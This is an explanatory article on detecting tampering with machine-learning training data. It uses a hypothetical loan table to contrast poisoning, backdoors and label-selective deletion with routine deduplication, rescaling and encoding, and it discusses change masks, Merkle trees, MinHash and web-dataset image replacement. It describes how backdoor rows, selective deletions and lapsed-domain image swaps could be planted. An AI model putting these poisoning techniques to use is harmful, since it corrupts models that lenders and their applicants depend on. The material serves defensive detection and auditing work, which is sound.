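# Telling malicious edits to training data from legitimate cleaning, deletion and transformation

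## How training data gets changed, and by whom

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but a machine-learning algorithm infers rules from a collection of examples called training data. Developers steer the outcome mainly by choosing and preparing those examples. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the rules, as *AI Data Security* (2025) warns throughout. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with other US agencies and with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Most alterations are legitimate. Companies clean, correct and convert their data many times before a model learns from it, which makes the rare malicious edit hard to pick out.

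Much training data is arranged in tables. A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay might keep a table of 10,000 past loans. Each row is one training example, also called a sample or a case. The columns hold the applicant number, income in dollars, age, employment type (salaried, self-employed, retired or unemployed), the branch that made the loan, and the outcome. The applicant number only identifies the row. Income, age, employment type and branch are features, which are measured properties of every example. The outcome is the label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. In this table, 8,000 rows have the label "repaid" and 2,000 have the label "defaulted".

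During training, an algorithm goes through the rows and adjusts the model to reduce a measure of its errors on the labels. This is called supervised learning (NIST, 2025). The trained model then predicts outcomes for new applicants, who don't have one yet.

### Why one table has many versions

Developers rarely train on records as they arrive. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), describes the usual steps. Selection discards records that fail a filter or a quality check. Pre-processing encodes values in a form the algorithm can use and attaches labels. Transformation adds modified copies of examples or reduces the set of features. Validation then checks for missing features and bias. Developers often repeat these steps, because analysis of the trained model may show that it needs more data.

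Each pass produces a new version, a snapshot of the dataset at one moment. The reasons for the changes are routine. Many algorithms work only on numbers, so somebody has to convert a value such as "retired" into a numeric code. Duplicate rows give some examples extra weight, and the NSA advises organisations to find and remove them because they can skew a model and make it generalise badly. Near-duplicates, which differ by an abbreviation or a typing error, are harder to find.

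Selection, pre-processing and transformation exist to modify data, so an attacker who takes over one of these steps can usually affect any property of the records that pass through it. Validation and training only need to read the dataset, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out. If a stored table changes while a training run is reading it, training therefore doesn't explain the change. Changes made during preparation are harder to judge, because preparation is supposed to change the data.

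### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. In NIST's definition, the attacker controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". The attacker may want the model to perform badly overall (an availability attack) or to be wrong about a few chosen cases (a targeted attack).

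A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in tabular data, gives the standard formal statement. Let *F* be the trained model, *x* any clean input, and *T* the operation that puts the trigger into an input. The attacker wants

*F*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*ₜ for every *x*,

where *y*ₜ is the answer that the attacker has chosen, say "repaid". The attacker also wants *F*(*x*), the answer without the trigger, to stay almost the same as a clean model's answer. That requirement is what makes backdoors hard to notice. A developer who tests the finished model on ordinary held-out rows sees ordinary accuracy, because none of those rows contains the trigger. A third quantity is the poisoning rate, *m*/*n*, for *m* poisoned examples added to *n* clean ones, and the attacker tries to keep it small.

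*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates attacks that touch only the training data from backdoor attacks, which also require someone to present the trigger once the model is in use. That extra requirement would be a real obstacle for many systems, but it is easy to meet with a lender's model because applicants fill in their own forms.

NIST traces the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, came in 2017. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so the model learned to connect the patch with the new label. Researchers have since poisoned tabular health and financial data, but most work on backdoors concerns images, and findings about image models do not necessarily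 apply to tables of loan data.

### Changing rows and adding rows

NIST's phrase "inserting or modifying" covers two acts that require different access and leave different traces. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues grade write access to a dataset more finely. The most powerful attacker can make arbitrary changes to the whole dataset. A less powerful one can make only limited changes, either to one part of the data or under some constraint, such as having to get past a human inspector. An attacker may also influence a dataset indirectly, for instance by tampering with the criteria that decide which records pass validation. Another may be able to add data but not read what is already there.

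Contributing data is the easy way to change a training set. A loan applicant who overstates their income adds a false row to the lender's table without needing a password. Goldblum and colleagues note that an attacker can publish corrupted material on the open web and wait for scraping software to collect it.

Changing an existing row requires more access than adding a false one, because the attacker has to reach the stored table, the scripts that rewrite it or its source. But a reviewer who kept the old version can compare the two, using hashes (short digital fingerprints) to show that something differs and a change mask to show which cells. If a row was false when it arrived, there is no accurate earlier version to compare it with, so the comparison can reveal only that the row is new.

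### Who can change stored data

**Insiders** already have permission to change the data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) distinguishes employees with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from employees recruited by a rival, a criminal group or a foreign state, who plant something subtle that lasts. Insiders also include contractors and hired data labelers. Hershkovitz adds AI agents with standing access to internal data, which an outsider could compromise and use to get in.

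A court case in Beijing involved a destructive insider. *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (每日经济新闻, August 2026) reported, citing China's top prosecution body, that the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model had ended. An algorithm engineer named Wang received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and had to pay the company a little over 204,000 yuan. The headline describes the act as wiping a database.

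**Intruders** have to break in to get the access that insiders hold legitimately. They can target the table itself or the code that prepares it. Hershkovitz describes attackers who compromise a preprocessing script and slip in their changes while the script is rescaling or augmenting the data. A few extra alterations do not stand out when the script is already rewriting every value in a column. Money is an obvious motive, as when a criminal group wants a fraud-detection model to overlook certain transactions.

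**Suppliers** can change data before the buyer sees it or after the buyer has decided to trust it. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses for pictures hosted on other people's sites. If a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and replace the picture without changing the list entry. NSA estimates that gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively costs about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Suppliers also make mistakes, and NSA's guidance notes that third-party data may be wrong "either unintentionally or through malicious intent".

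**Faulty scripts** can do large-scale damage without any malicious intent. Equifax, one of the largest US credit-reporting companies, changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022. According to a consent order from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2025), some scoring models then calculated date-based attributes, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax's own analysis found that more than 600,000 consumers had received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 saw a drop of 25 points or more. A separate coding error that March duplicated disputed debt records in 46,400 consumer files, and the company did not finish removing the copies until at least November.

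The CFPB attributed all this to coding failures. The errors were in scores and attributes that Equifax sold, and the order does not concern training data. But if a lender bought those attributes during the three weeks and stored them as features, the resulting column would have been wrong for some applicants and right for others, even though nobody meant any harm.

### Intent and pattern

The definition of data poisoning includes the word "deliberately", so identifying poisoning requires knowing why someone changed the data. Analyzing the data cannot settle this, because a table records only values, and two people with opposite purposes can enter the same ones.

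Even in the Beijing case, the missing files would look the same whether the engineer deleted them deliberately or by mistake. DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, a machine-written news brief, gives the loss as 89 terabytes of core training data and describes the deletion as a mistake. That description seems at odds with the prison sentence, and a machine-written brief is weak evidence for it.

NSA guidance says that gradual change in incoming data is more likely to be drift, which comes from the world or an upstream system, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be poisoning. This is a reasonable first guess, but drift can also be abrupt. The guidance lists an upstream change of units from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and a change of units normally happens all at once. An attacker can also poison data slowly.

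A pattern in the data can raise or lower the odds of tampering, and how much depends on how often legitimate edits leave the same pattern. Because legitimate edits vastly outnumber malicious ones, a pattern they produce even occasionally will yield mostly false alarms. An odd pattern therefore justifies checking evidence outside the data itself, such as the access logs, the script that made the change, the person who ran it, and the data's provenance, meaning the record of where the data came from and each operation applied to it. Official advice that people sign their revisions supports this kind of check. A change that looks routine may also be malicious.

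### The lender's next version

Suppose that the lender's data team prepares its table for training and saves a new version. Four things have happened to it.

The team has removed 300 duplicate rows, of which 240 had the label "repaid" and 60 "defaulted". That leaves 9,700 rows, 7,760 repaid and 1,940 defaulted. It has divided income by 1,000, so that $48,200 becomes 48.2. It has replaced the four employment types with the codes 0 to 3. And in 40 of the remaining rows, all with the label "repaid", income now stands at 61.777, a value that no other row has. Three invented applicants show what this looks like from close up:

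| Applicant | Income, old | Income, new | Employment, old | Employment, new | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 48,200 | 48.2 | salaried | 0 | repaid |
| 2977 | 35,900 | 61.777 | self-employed | 1 | repaid |
| 6310 | 27,500 | 27.5 | retired | 2 | defaulted |

Applicant 2977 should have an income of 35.9, not 61.777. A check for impossible or extreme values would miss this because 61.777 corresponds to an ordinary salary of $61,777.

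If the edit was malicious, the 40 rows are a backdoor. One exact income always goes with repayment, so the model may learn to approve anyone who declares it. The attacker would not have had to change any labels, only to pick rows that already had the right one. NIST calls attacks without control over labels "clean-label" attacks, and notes that they typically need more poisoned examples to work. Whether 40 rows, about 0.4 per cent of the table, would be enough depends on the model. Hershkovitz cites experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters, so even a tiny share of poisoned data can be dangerous, though results for language models may not apply to a model trained on a loan table.

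The changes could also be innocent. A repair script may have found 40 incomes that it could not verify and replaced them with a default value, and it may have run only on accounts that the lender had closed after full repayment. The table alone does not show whether the changes were malicious.

A reviewer who has to sort changes like these can start from three rules of thumb, all of which have exceptions:

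1. Deleting rows, rescaling a whole column and re-encoding categories are normally harmless.
2. A partial edit, which changes a feature in some rows in a way that no single rule for the whole column explains, deserves suspicion.
3. A target pattern, which states the rows, columns and values that should change and how, gives a baseline for spotting every other change.

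## Comparing two versions cell by cell

Each of the three rules depends on knowing which rows, columns or cells have changed. If both versions of a table survive, a reviewer can find out by lining them up and comparing every value. The result is a change mask, a table of yes and no entries showing whether each cell differs.

### Matching rows and columns

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Match the rows. Each row needs a key, a value that identifies it and stays the same from one version to the next. The lender can use the applicant number.
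2. Match the columns, usually by name.
3. List the rows and columns that appear in only one version. They have no partner to compare with, so they stay outside the mask.
4. Compare the remaining cells pair by pair and mark each pair that differs.

In symbols, let *D*(*k*, *c*) be the old value for key *k* in column *c*, and *D*′(*k*, *c*) the new value. For every key and column that both versions contain, the mask has the entry

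*M*(*k*, *c*) = yes if *D*(*k*, *c*) ≠ *D*′(*k*, *c*), and no otherwise.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the key used to match rows between versions. A row's position in the file is a bad key because deleting one row moves every later row up one place. A row's whole content is no better, because any edit to the row breaks the match. With that key, the lender's reviewer would find 10,000 old rows missing and 9,700 new ones in their place.

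Dolt, a database that stores past versions of its tables, matches rows by key. DoltHub's *Efficient Diff on Prolly-Trees* (2020) explains the method. Both versions are sorted by key, and the program compares the next unread key on each side. If the keys match, it compares the two rows. If the old version has the smaller key, that row was deleted, and if the new version has the smaller key, that row was added. When the keys differ, the program moves forward only on the side with the smaller key. A deleted row therefore produces one entry in the list of differences and doesn't affect the others.

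The method works only if each key occurs once in each version. Suppose the lender's 300 duplicates were loans that clerks had entered twice, the second time under a new applicant number. Each number then belongs to one row, and 300 numbers disappear when the team removes the copies. If the copies had shared numbers with the originals, the reviewer would need something else, such as the date of entry, to tell them apart.

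Somebody may also have changed the key itself. A row that gets a new applicant number shows up as one deletion and one addition, even if its other values are the same, and any edit made along with the renumbering does not appear in the mask. Checking whether the added rows closely resemble the deleted ones can reveal this.

Even comparing two cells can go wrong. The number 48200 and the text "48200" look alike on screen but are different values to most programs. Saving and reloading a file can alter the last decimal place of a number. In many programming languages the marker for a missing number does not equal itself, so a simple equality check marks every empty cell as changed. A reviewer can ignore numerical differences below some tolerance, but a large tolerance will also hide small edits.

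### The lender's mask

The lender's two versions share 9,700 applicant numbers and five columns besides the number itself, which makes 48,500 pairs of cells. Assume that nobody declared an income of zero, which would stay zero after division by 1,000. The mask then looks like this:

| Applicant | Income | Age | Employment | Branch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
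| 2977 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 6310 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Cells marked "yes" in all 9,700 rows | 9,700 | 0 | 9,700 | 0 | 0 |

Beside the mask stands a list of 300 missing rows. There are no new rows, and no columns have appeared or vanished.

The mask shows that no label, age or branch changed in the surviving rows. But it records only whether a value changed, not how, so applicant 2977, one of the 40 with an altered income, has the same mask entries as applicant 1042, whose income the team only rescaled. Rescaling changed every income, so the mask doesn't distinguish the 40 altered cells from the rest. Finding them takes a further step, such as fitting a rule to the column and looking for cells that break it.

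If the team had saved the table after rescaling and before the 40 edits, the mask between that version and the final one would mark only the 40 edited cells in the income column. This is a good reason to save a version after every step of preparation. Saving versions doesn't help when one script makes both changes in a single pass, as in the compromised preprocessing scripts that Hershkovitz describes.

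### Shapes and the operations behind them

Common operations leave recognisable shapes in a comparison:

| What the comparison shows | Operations that often cause it |
|---|---|
| Missing rows | removing duplicates, filtering, sampling |
| New rows | adding fresh records, oversampling a rare class |
| A missing column | dropping a feature |
| A new column | deriving a feature, joining another table |
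| One missing column and several new ones | one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column |
| A full column of marks | rescaling, replacing categories with codes |
| Scattered marks | filling in missing values, correcting errors, tampering |

*Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm based on shapes like these. The software monitors a data-preparation script written in Python and records the provenance of individual cells by comparing the table before and after each operation. It doesn't need to read the operation's code, so it also works on operations its designers never anticipated.

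Suppose that the table has *m* rows and *n* columns before an operation and *m*′ rows and *n*′ columns after it. The algorithm looks at the shape of the table before it looks at the values:

- If *m*′ < *m*, it records that the operation removed rows. If *m*′ > *m*, it records that the operation added some.
- If *n*′ > *n*, it records the new columns and remembers their names. If the next operation removes columns, the algorithm infers that the new columns came from the removed ones. This is how it recognises one-hot encoding, which programmers usually carry out in two commands.
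- It then goes through the values one column at a time. If a column has fewer missing values than before, it records that the operation filled gaps, and assumes that each filled value could depend on every old value in the column.
- If values in a column have changed in some other way, it records a transformation and links each new value to the old value in the same cell.

For the lender, the algorithm would record that rows were removed, and then that income and employment type were transformed. It would not single out the 40 incomes, because it treats a column as transformed if "some or all" of its values have changed. Even if somebody had altered those 40 cells in a separate step, the algorithm would record that step as a transformation of the income column, just like the rescaling. That is adequate for provenance, but a reviewer looking for tampering needs to distinguish changes to a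 whole column from changes to part of one.

Counting rows also misses changes that matching them would catch. If an operation removes 300 rows and adds 300 others, *m*′ still equals *m*, and only a comparison of keys would show the exchange. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge another limit. When users write their own functions, the algorithm can detect which rows changed but not which inputs caused the change, so it treats every input as a cause.

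### Hashes of files, rows and cells

Comparing cells requires both versions in full. A hash is a much smaller record of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash, and identical files always give identical hashes. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

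A hash of the whole file shows only whether the file has changed. Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, give the example of an attacker who flips one label in a training set of 100,000 rows. The hash no longer matches, but it would also fail to match if the attacker had replaced every row. The size of the difference between two hashes doesn't indicate how much the files differ.

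This answer is useless for the lender's new version. The team meant to change the file, so the hash would differ whether or not anyone had altered the 40 incomes. A file hash is more useful between the end of preparation and the start of training, when any mismatch is unexpected.

Harmless storage changes, such as sorting the rows differently or saving the file with another kind of line ending, also produce a new hash from the same values. Dolt avoids some of these mismatches by hashing the table's contents in a fixed arrangement. Two tables with the same columns and rows get the same hash no matter which sequence of commands produced them (DoltHub, 2024).

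A user of Ultralytics' image-recognition software reported this problem in a thread on the company's forum, *Breaking Reproducibility Due to In-place Data Patching*. The user said the training software kept "restoring" supposedly corrupt JPEG files and saving them over the originals. The user's version-control tool, DVC, detected that the files had changed but could not show what had changed in them. The files opened normally, so viewing them did not reveal the changes either.

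Hashes that each cover less data locate a change more precisely. One hash per row, stored under the applicant number, would identify every row that differs. In the lender's case that means all 9,700 surviving rows, because each contains a rescaled income and a new employment code. One hash per cell restores the full change mask but requires computing and storing tens of thousands of hashes.

### A Merkle tree with one leaf per cell

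A Merkle tree combines many small hashes into a single one without losing the ability to locate a change. Most such systems split a file into rows or fixed-size blocks. Ali and Cassioli split a table into columns and cells instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Hash each cell together with its column name and row number. An income of 48,200 in row 3 would become the hash of the text "col:income:3:48200". These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
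2. Within each column, join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair. Repeat with the results until one hash remains, the column root. A hash without a partner pairs with itself.
3. Hash each column root together with the column's name.
4. Join these column hashes in the same way until one hash remains for the whole table.

Changing a cell changes its leaf, every hash on the path above it and the final root. Someone who has both trees can start from the root, find the column that differs and follow the mismatches down to the cell. In a column of 10,000 rows, the path is about 14 steps.

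The owner publishes the root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are extremely hard to rewrite. Anyone who later receives the table can recompute its root and compare it with the published one. If the two differ, the recipient needs an authentic copy of the old version to find the change, because the published root doesn't show where it is. The recipient accepts a copy as authentic only if it reproduces the published root, so the copy can come from an untrusted source.

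It also protects only against changes made after publication. If somebody altered the lender's 40 incomes before the team computed the root, the altered table would pass verification.

Hashing every cell takes longer than hashing every line. Ali and Cassioli measured both on small synthetic tables:

| Rows | Columns | One leaf per cell | One leaf per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 21.8 ms | 5.3 ms |
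| 50 | 10 | 66.4 ms | 6.7 ms |
| 50 | 30 | 194.8 ms | 6.6 ms |
| 200 | 10 | 248 ms | 25 ms |
| 800 | 10 | 995 ms | 98 ms |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells. At the same rate of about an eighth of a millisecond per cell, the lender's original table of 60,000 cells would take between seven and eight seconds, which is tolerable for a job the owner does once per version. Tables with billions of cells would need faster code. The tests covered no file larger than 2 megabytes.

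To test whether the tree could locate an edit, Ali and Cassioli appended two characters to one random cell and compared the trees, eight times for each of the three 50-row tables. The tree identified the exact cell every time. The line-by-line version identified only the row, which left a person up to 30 cells to inspect. Ali and Cassioli point out that the perfect score follows from the design, since every cell has its own leaf. The trials confirm that the code works but provide little evidence about real poisoning, which the paper leaves to future work. Ali and Cassioli also concede that a signed list of column hashes, without a tree, would locate single changes equally well.

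### How one deleted row flags all the others

The design fails on a common edit, deleting a row. Each leaf contains the row number, so a deletion gives every later row a new number and a new leaf. When Ali and Cassioli deleted one row from a table of 20, the comparison flagged every row after it, with 11 to 15 cells flagged in each column. The count varied because some cells contained the same value as the cell they replaced. Inserting a row had the same effect, and renaming a column flagged all 20 of its cells.

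If the 300 duplicates were scattered at random through the lender's file, only about 32 rows on average would come before the first deletion. Every row after that would be compared with the wrong row. In the outcome column, where 80 per cent of labels are "repaid" and 20 per cent "defaulted", two unrelated rows disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The comparison would therefore report about 3,100 changed labels even though nobody had changed any. A reviewer might reasonably mistake this for a large label-flipping attack.

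Other file formats have the same weakness. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, tested Parquet, a format that stores tables by column. When its engineers deleted one row from the middle of a file, the first half still matched the stored copy, but the rest was all new blocks.

If each leaf contained the applicant number instead of the row number, a surviving row would keep its leaf hashes wherever it moved. The pairs higher up would still change, because a deletion changes which leaves are adjacent. One remedy is to let the content determine where each block begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* illustrates this with a file in five blocks. Inserting two characters into the third changes only that block if the boundaries depend on content, but changes every later block too if blocks have a fixed size. Dolt combines this idea with sorting by key. Its data structure, described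 in DoltHub's *Prolly Trees*, lets a program skip any part of the table whose hash is the same in both versions.

### Estimating how much two datasets overlap

Sometimes a reviewer has no copy of the old data and wants only to know whether two models learned from roughly the same examples. Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a prototype that the security company released in May 2025, reduces a dataset to a fingerprint of 400 hashes for this purpose. Comparing two fingerprints gives an estimate of the Jaccard index, the number of examples that both datasets contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

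*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Datasig first hashes every example. It then applies MinHash, which in its standard form scrambles the hashes in 400 different ways and keeps the smallest value from each. For each scrambling, the probability that two datasets have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard index. The share of matching values among the 400 therefore estimates the index, with an error of around 5 percentage points.

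Trail of Bits tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Comparing the full training set with half of it gave an estimated overlap of 52.5 per cent, against a true value of 50. Comparing the test set with the merged training and test sets gave 13 per cent, against a true value of 14.28.

The method estimates how much two datasets overlap, whereas a change mask marks which cells differ. The estimate barely changes after the kind of small edits a poisoner makes, but routine preparation can make a table look like a different dataset. Suppose each row of the lender's table counts as one example. If someone altered 40 of the original 10,000 rows and did nothing else, the two versions would share 9,960 of 10,040 distinct rows, an index of 99.2 per cent. Their fingerprints would probably differ in about three of their 400 places, with a 4 per cent chance of not differing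 at all. If only one row were altered, the chance of identical fingerprints would rise to about 92 per cent. Legitimate rescaling changes every row, so the estimated similarity falls to zero even though the two tables hold the same information.

### Images that change on the web

Exact comparison is harder for image datasets that consist of web addresses, because every download is in effect a new version. The address is the key, and the image is the cell that may have changed.

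Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, proposed that maintainers publish a hash of each image so that users could discard any image that no longer matched. They tried this on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites re-encode, crop and resize their images or replace them with sharper copies, and each of these changes alters the hash, just as a malicious replacement would. A user who discarded every mismatch would have been left with a third of the original dataset.

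A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it summarises how an image looks, so a resized photograph keeps roughly the same value. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to keep the original's perceptual hash, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. The maintainers of six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes after the researchers contacted them, even though using these hashes means losing some images.

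The same team searched for attacks that had already happened. Changed images were far too common to be a signal on their own, so the researchers looked for domains that hosted changed images and had also changed owner since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they examined every domain with more than ten images. Comparing the images by appearance revealed one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact hashes revealed two more, but both were false alarms. Their owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed them, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

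LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only an embedding of each image, a list of numbers that summarises its content. By April 2022, five months after the release date they give, 175 million images had changed by this measure, and by August 183 million had. About three-quarters of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that appeared malicious.

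This is decent evidence that nobody had bought domains to poison these datasets on a large scale. It is weaker evidence against small attacks, because the team inspected only a tiny fraction of the affected domains in LAION-400M. The search would also have missed an intruder who broke into a website without buying its domain, or an attacker whose replacements closely resembled the originals.

Later work has measured how much of such datasets survives but has not repeated the search for attacks. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) explains that CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions, does include a hash for each image in its list of addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1 per cent of the links attempted in a large download from DataComp, the project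 behind CommonPool, had returned a file by 3 April 2026. That figure doesn't show how many of the files were still the original ones.

*RefinedGAW* (2026) measures exact matches for web pages and PDFs from German academic sites. In an attempt on 3 August 2026 to download a sample of 20,000 documents again, about 36 per cent of the web pages and 40 per cent of the PDFs were still available. Of the PDFs that could be downloaded, 56 per cent were byte-for-byte identical to the archived file. Only 36 per cent of those identical files produced the same text as before, because PDF text extraction software doesn't always give the same output. A reviewer who compared hashes of the extracted text would therefore mark most of the identical files as changed. Hashing the downloaded file before any processing avoids that error.

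## Deleting rows

A change mask leaves out deleted rows, so the reviewer has to find them in the old version and check what they had in common. Deletions usually have a routine explanation.

### Ordinary reasons for deletion

Common legitimate reasons for deleting rows include duplicates and missing values. *Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (2023), a research review, states that a model can take in only complete records, so developers either fill the gaps or remove the rows. Some algorithms do tolerate gaps, however. People may also ask a company to erase their data, as European Union data protection law entitles them to do in many circumstances. The NSA recommends keeping training data in a signed database that only allows additions, but accepts that organisations may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant.

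Deletion is normally harmless for two reasons. It adds no false value, since every surviving row keeps the values it had. And if the reason for deletion has nothing to do with the label, the proportions in the table stay about the same. Let *p* be the share of rows with some label before the deletion, *q* the share among the deleted rows, and *d* the fraction of the table that goes. The share afterwards is

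*p*′ = (*p* − *dq*) / (1 − *d*),

so the change is

*p*′ − *p* = *d*(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *d*).

When *q* equals *p*, the change is zero however large *d* is. The lender's team removed 300 duplicates, of which 60, or 20 per cent, were defaults. The whole table had the same share, so the default rate stayed at exactly 20 per cent. A random deletion would rarely leave the rate exactly unchanged, but it would come close. About 95 per cent of the time, 300 rows picked at random would include between 47 and 73 defaults, and deleting them would leave a default rate between 19.9 and 20.1 per cent.

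### Large deletions can be routine

N-BaIoT is a dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices, some of it ordinary and some produced by two families of malicious software. When Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) prepared it for their experiments in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, they removed 722,725 exact duplicates from its 1,772,641 rows, or about 41 per cent. The remaining 1,049,916 rows included every distinct row in the original, but a reviewer who saw only the row counts might suspect that somebody had destroyed the dataset.

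If the lender lost 41 per cent of its rows at random, its default rate would still almost always be between 19.3 and 20.7 per cent. The main effect would be a loss of precision, because a model learns less reliably from fewer examples, and small groups would be affected most. A branch with only three loans would lose all three rows about 7 per cent of the time.

Removing duplicates can change the proportions of a dataset because it doesn't remove rows at random. If malicious traffic repeats more than ordinary traffic, removing the copies lowers its share of the data. Nassiri and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing equal numbers of ordinary and malicious rows for each experiment. A lender that trained on the whole table would have to check whether removing duplicates had changed the share of each kind of row.

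Legitimate deletion can also make a model worse. *CleanML* (2019), a study of how cleaning affects classification, compared models trained on data before and after duplicates were removed. In its largest set of comparisons, models improved in 12, got worse in 25 and showed no significant difference in 75. One problem was that the software for finding duplicates often flagged rows that weren't duplicates. A drop in accuracy after a deletion is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

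### Selective deletion

The exception is a deletion that selects rows by their label, or by something closely related to it. For example, in a variant of the lender's table, one branch has 1,000 rows, 400 of them defaults. Somebody deletes 300 of those defaults and changes nothing else.

| | Rows before | Defaults before | Default rate before | Rows after | Defaults after | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
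| This branch | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 700 | 100 | 14.3% |
| Other branches | 9,000 | 1,600 | 17.8% | 9,000 | 1,600 | 17.8% |
| Whole table | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 9,700 | 1,700 | 17.5% |

The branch's default rate was more than twice that of the other branches and is now lower than theirs. A model trained on the new version may learn that the branch's customers are safer than average and approve more of them, which would suit a manager whose bonus depends on lending volume. Yet the default rate for the whole table has fallen by only 2.5 percentage points, which a reviewer could easily attribute to a good year.

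The dataset is missing 300 rows, the same number as when the team removed duplicates, and the values in the remaining rows are unchanged. Each remaining row is accurate, but the proportions across the dataset are now wrong, so a search for wrong values will find nothing.

NIST's definition of poisoning, quoted earlier, mentions inserting and modifying examples but not deleting them. Other researchers count deletion explicitly. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists six kinds of attacker, one of whom can only delete a limited number of examples. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes "training data reduction", in which an insider or supplier removes or withholds useful data. Its example is a participant in a legal AI project who holds back every document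 about a particular statute. The paper expects such a model to be ignorant of the subject rather than to learn something false. That is plausible for missing documents, but the lender's model would learn something false about the branch. (If a supplier withholds rows before the buyer saves a first version, comparing versions can't reveal it, because the rows were never there.)

An attacker can also delete rows to cause one chosen error. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, tried to make a model misclassify a single test case by removing genuine training examples. They never removed more than the square root of the number of examples, which for the lender would be 100 rows out of 10,000. The attack typically succeeded 80 to 100 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the learning method, and less often when the attacker didn't.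 Overall accuracy hardly changed in either case, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the attack.

Nassiri and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They simulated an attacker who could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows a model was trained on but could not alter any. The attacker favoured rows that closely resembled rows of the opposite class. Even when these made up 20 per cent of the training data, none of the three models tested lost accuracy in any consistent way. But the study tried only one way of choosing rows, on two datasets that were very easy to classify. It also measured accuracy over many cases, whereas Barash and colleagues targeted a single case, so the two findings are compatible.

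### How few deletions can reverse a conclusion

For reasons unrelated to sabotage, statisticians have studied whether published results depend on a handful of observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the small set of rows whose removal would change a result the most.

Trying every possible set is hopeless. With 400 rows, there are about a billion ways to remove four, and at one second per analysis the search would take more than 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use an approximation instead:

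1. Give every row a weight of 1. Deleting a row means setting its weight to 0.
2. For each row, calculate how fast the result changes as its weight changes. This is the row's influence score, *ψ*.
3. Estimate the effect of deleting a set of rows as minus the sum of their scores.
4. Sort the scores and pick the rows whose removal pushes the result furthest in the chosen direction.
5. Run the analysis again without those rows, to confirm that the result really changes.

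They applied this to a trial of about 16,500 households in Mexico that measured how access to small loans affected the profits of household businesses. The estimated effect was a loss of $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. That reversal means little on its own, because the original estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But removing 15 particular households, less than 0.1 per cent of the sample, changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

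Several other published results, including some on the health effects of Medicaid in Oregon, changed sign when the researchers removed less than 1 per cent of the data. Others kept the same sign even when the researchers removed 5 or 10 per cent.

The difference depends mainly on a ratio of signal to noise. Let Δ be the change needed to overturn the conclusion, and *σ* the noise, which is roughly the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of rows. Under the approximation, deleting a fraction *α* of the rows can overturn the conclusion if

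Δ / *σ* ≤ *T*,

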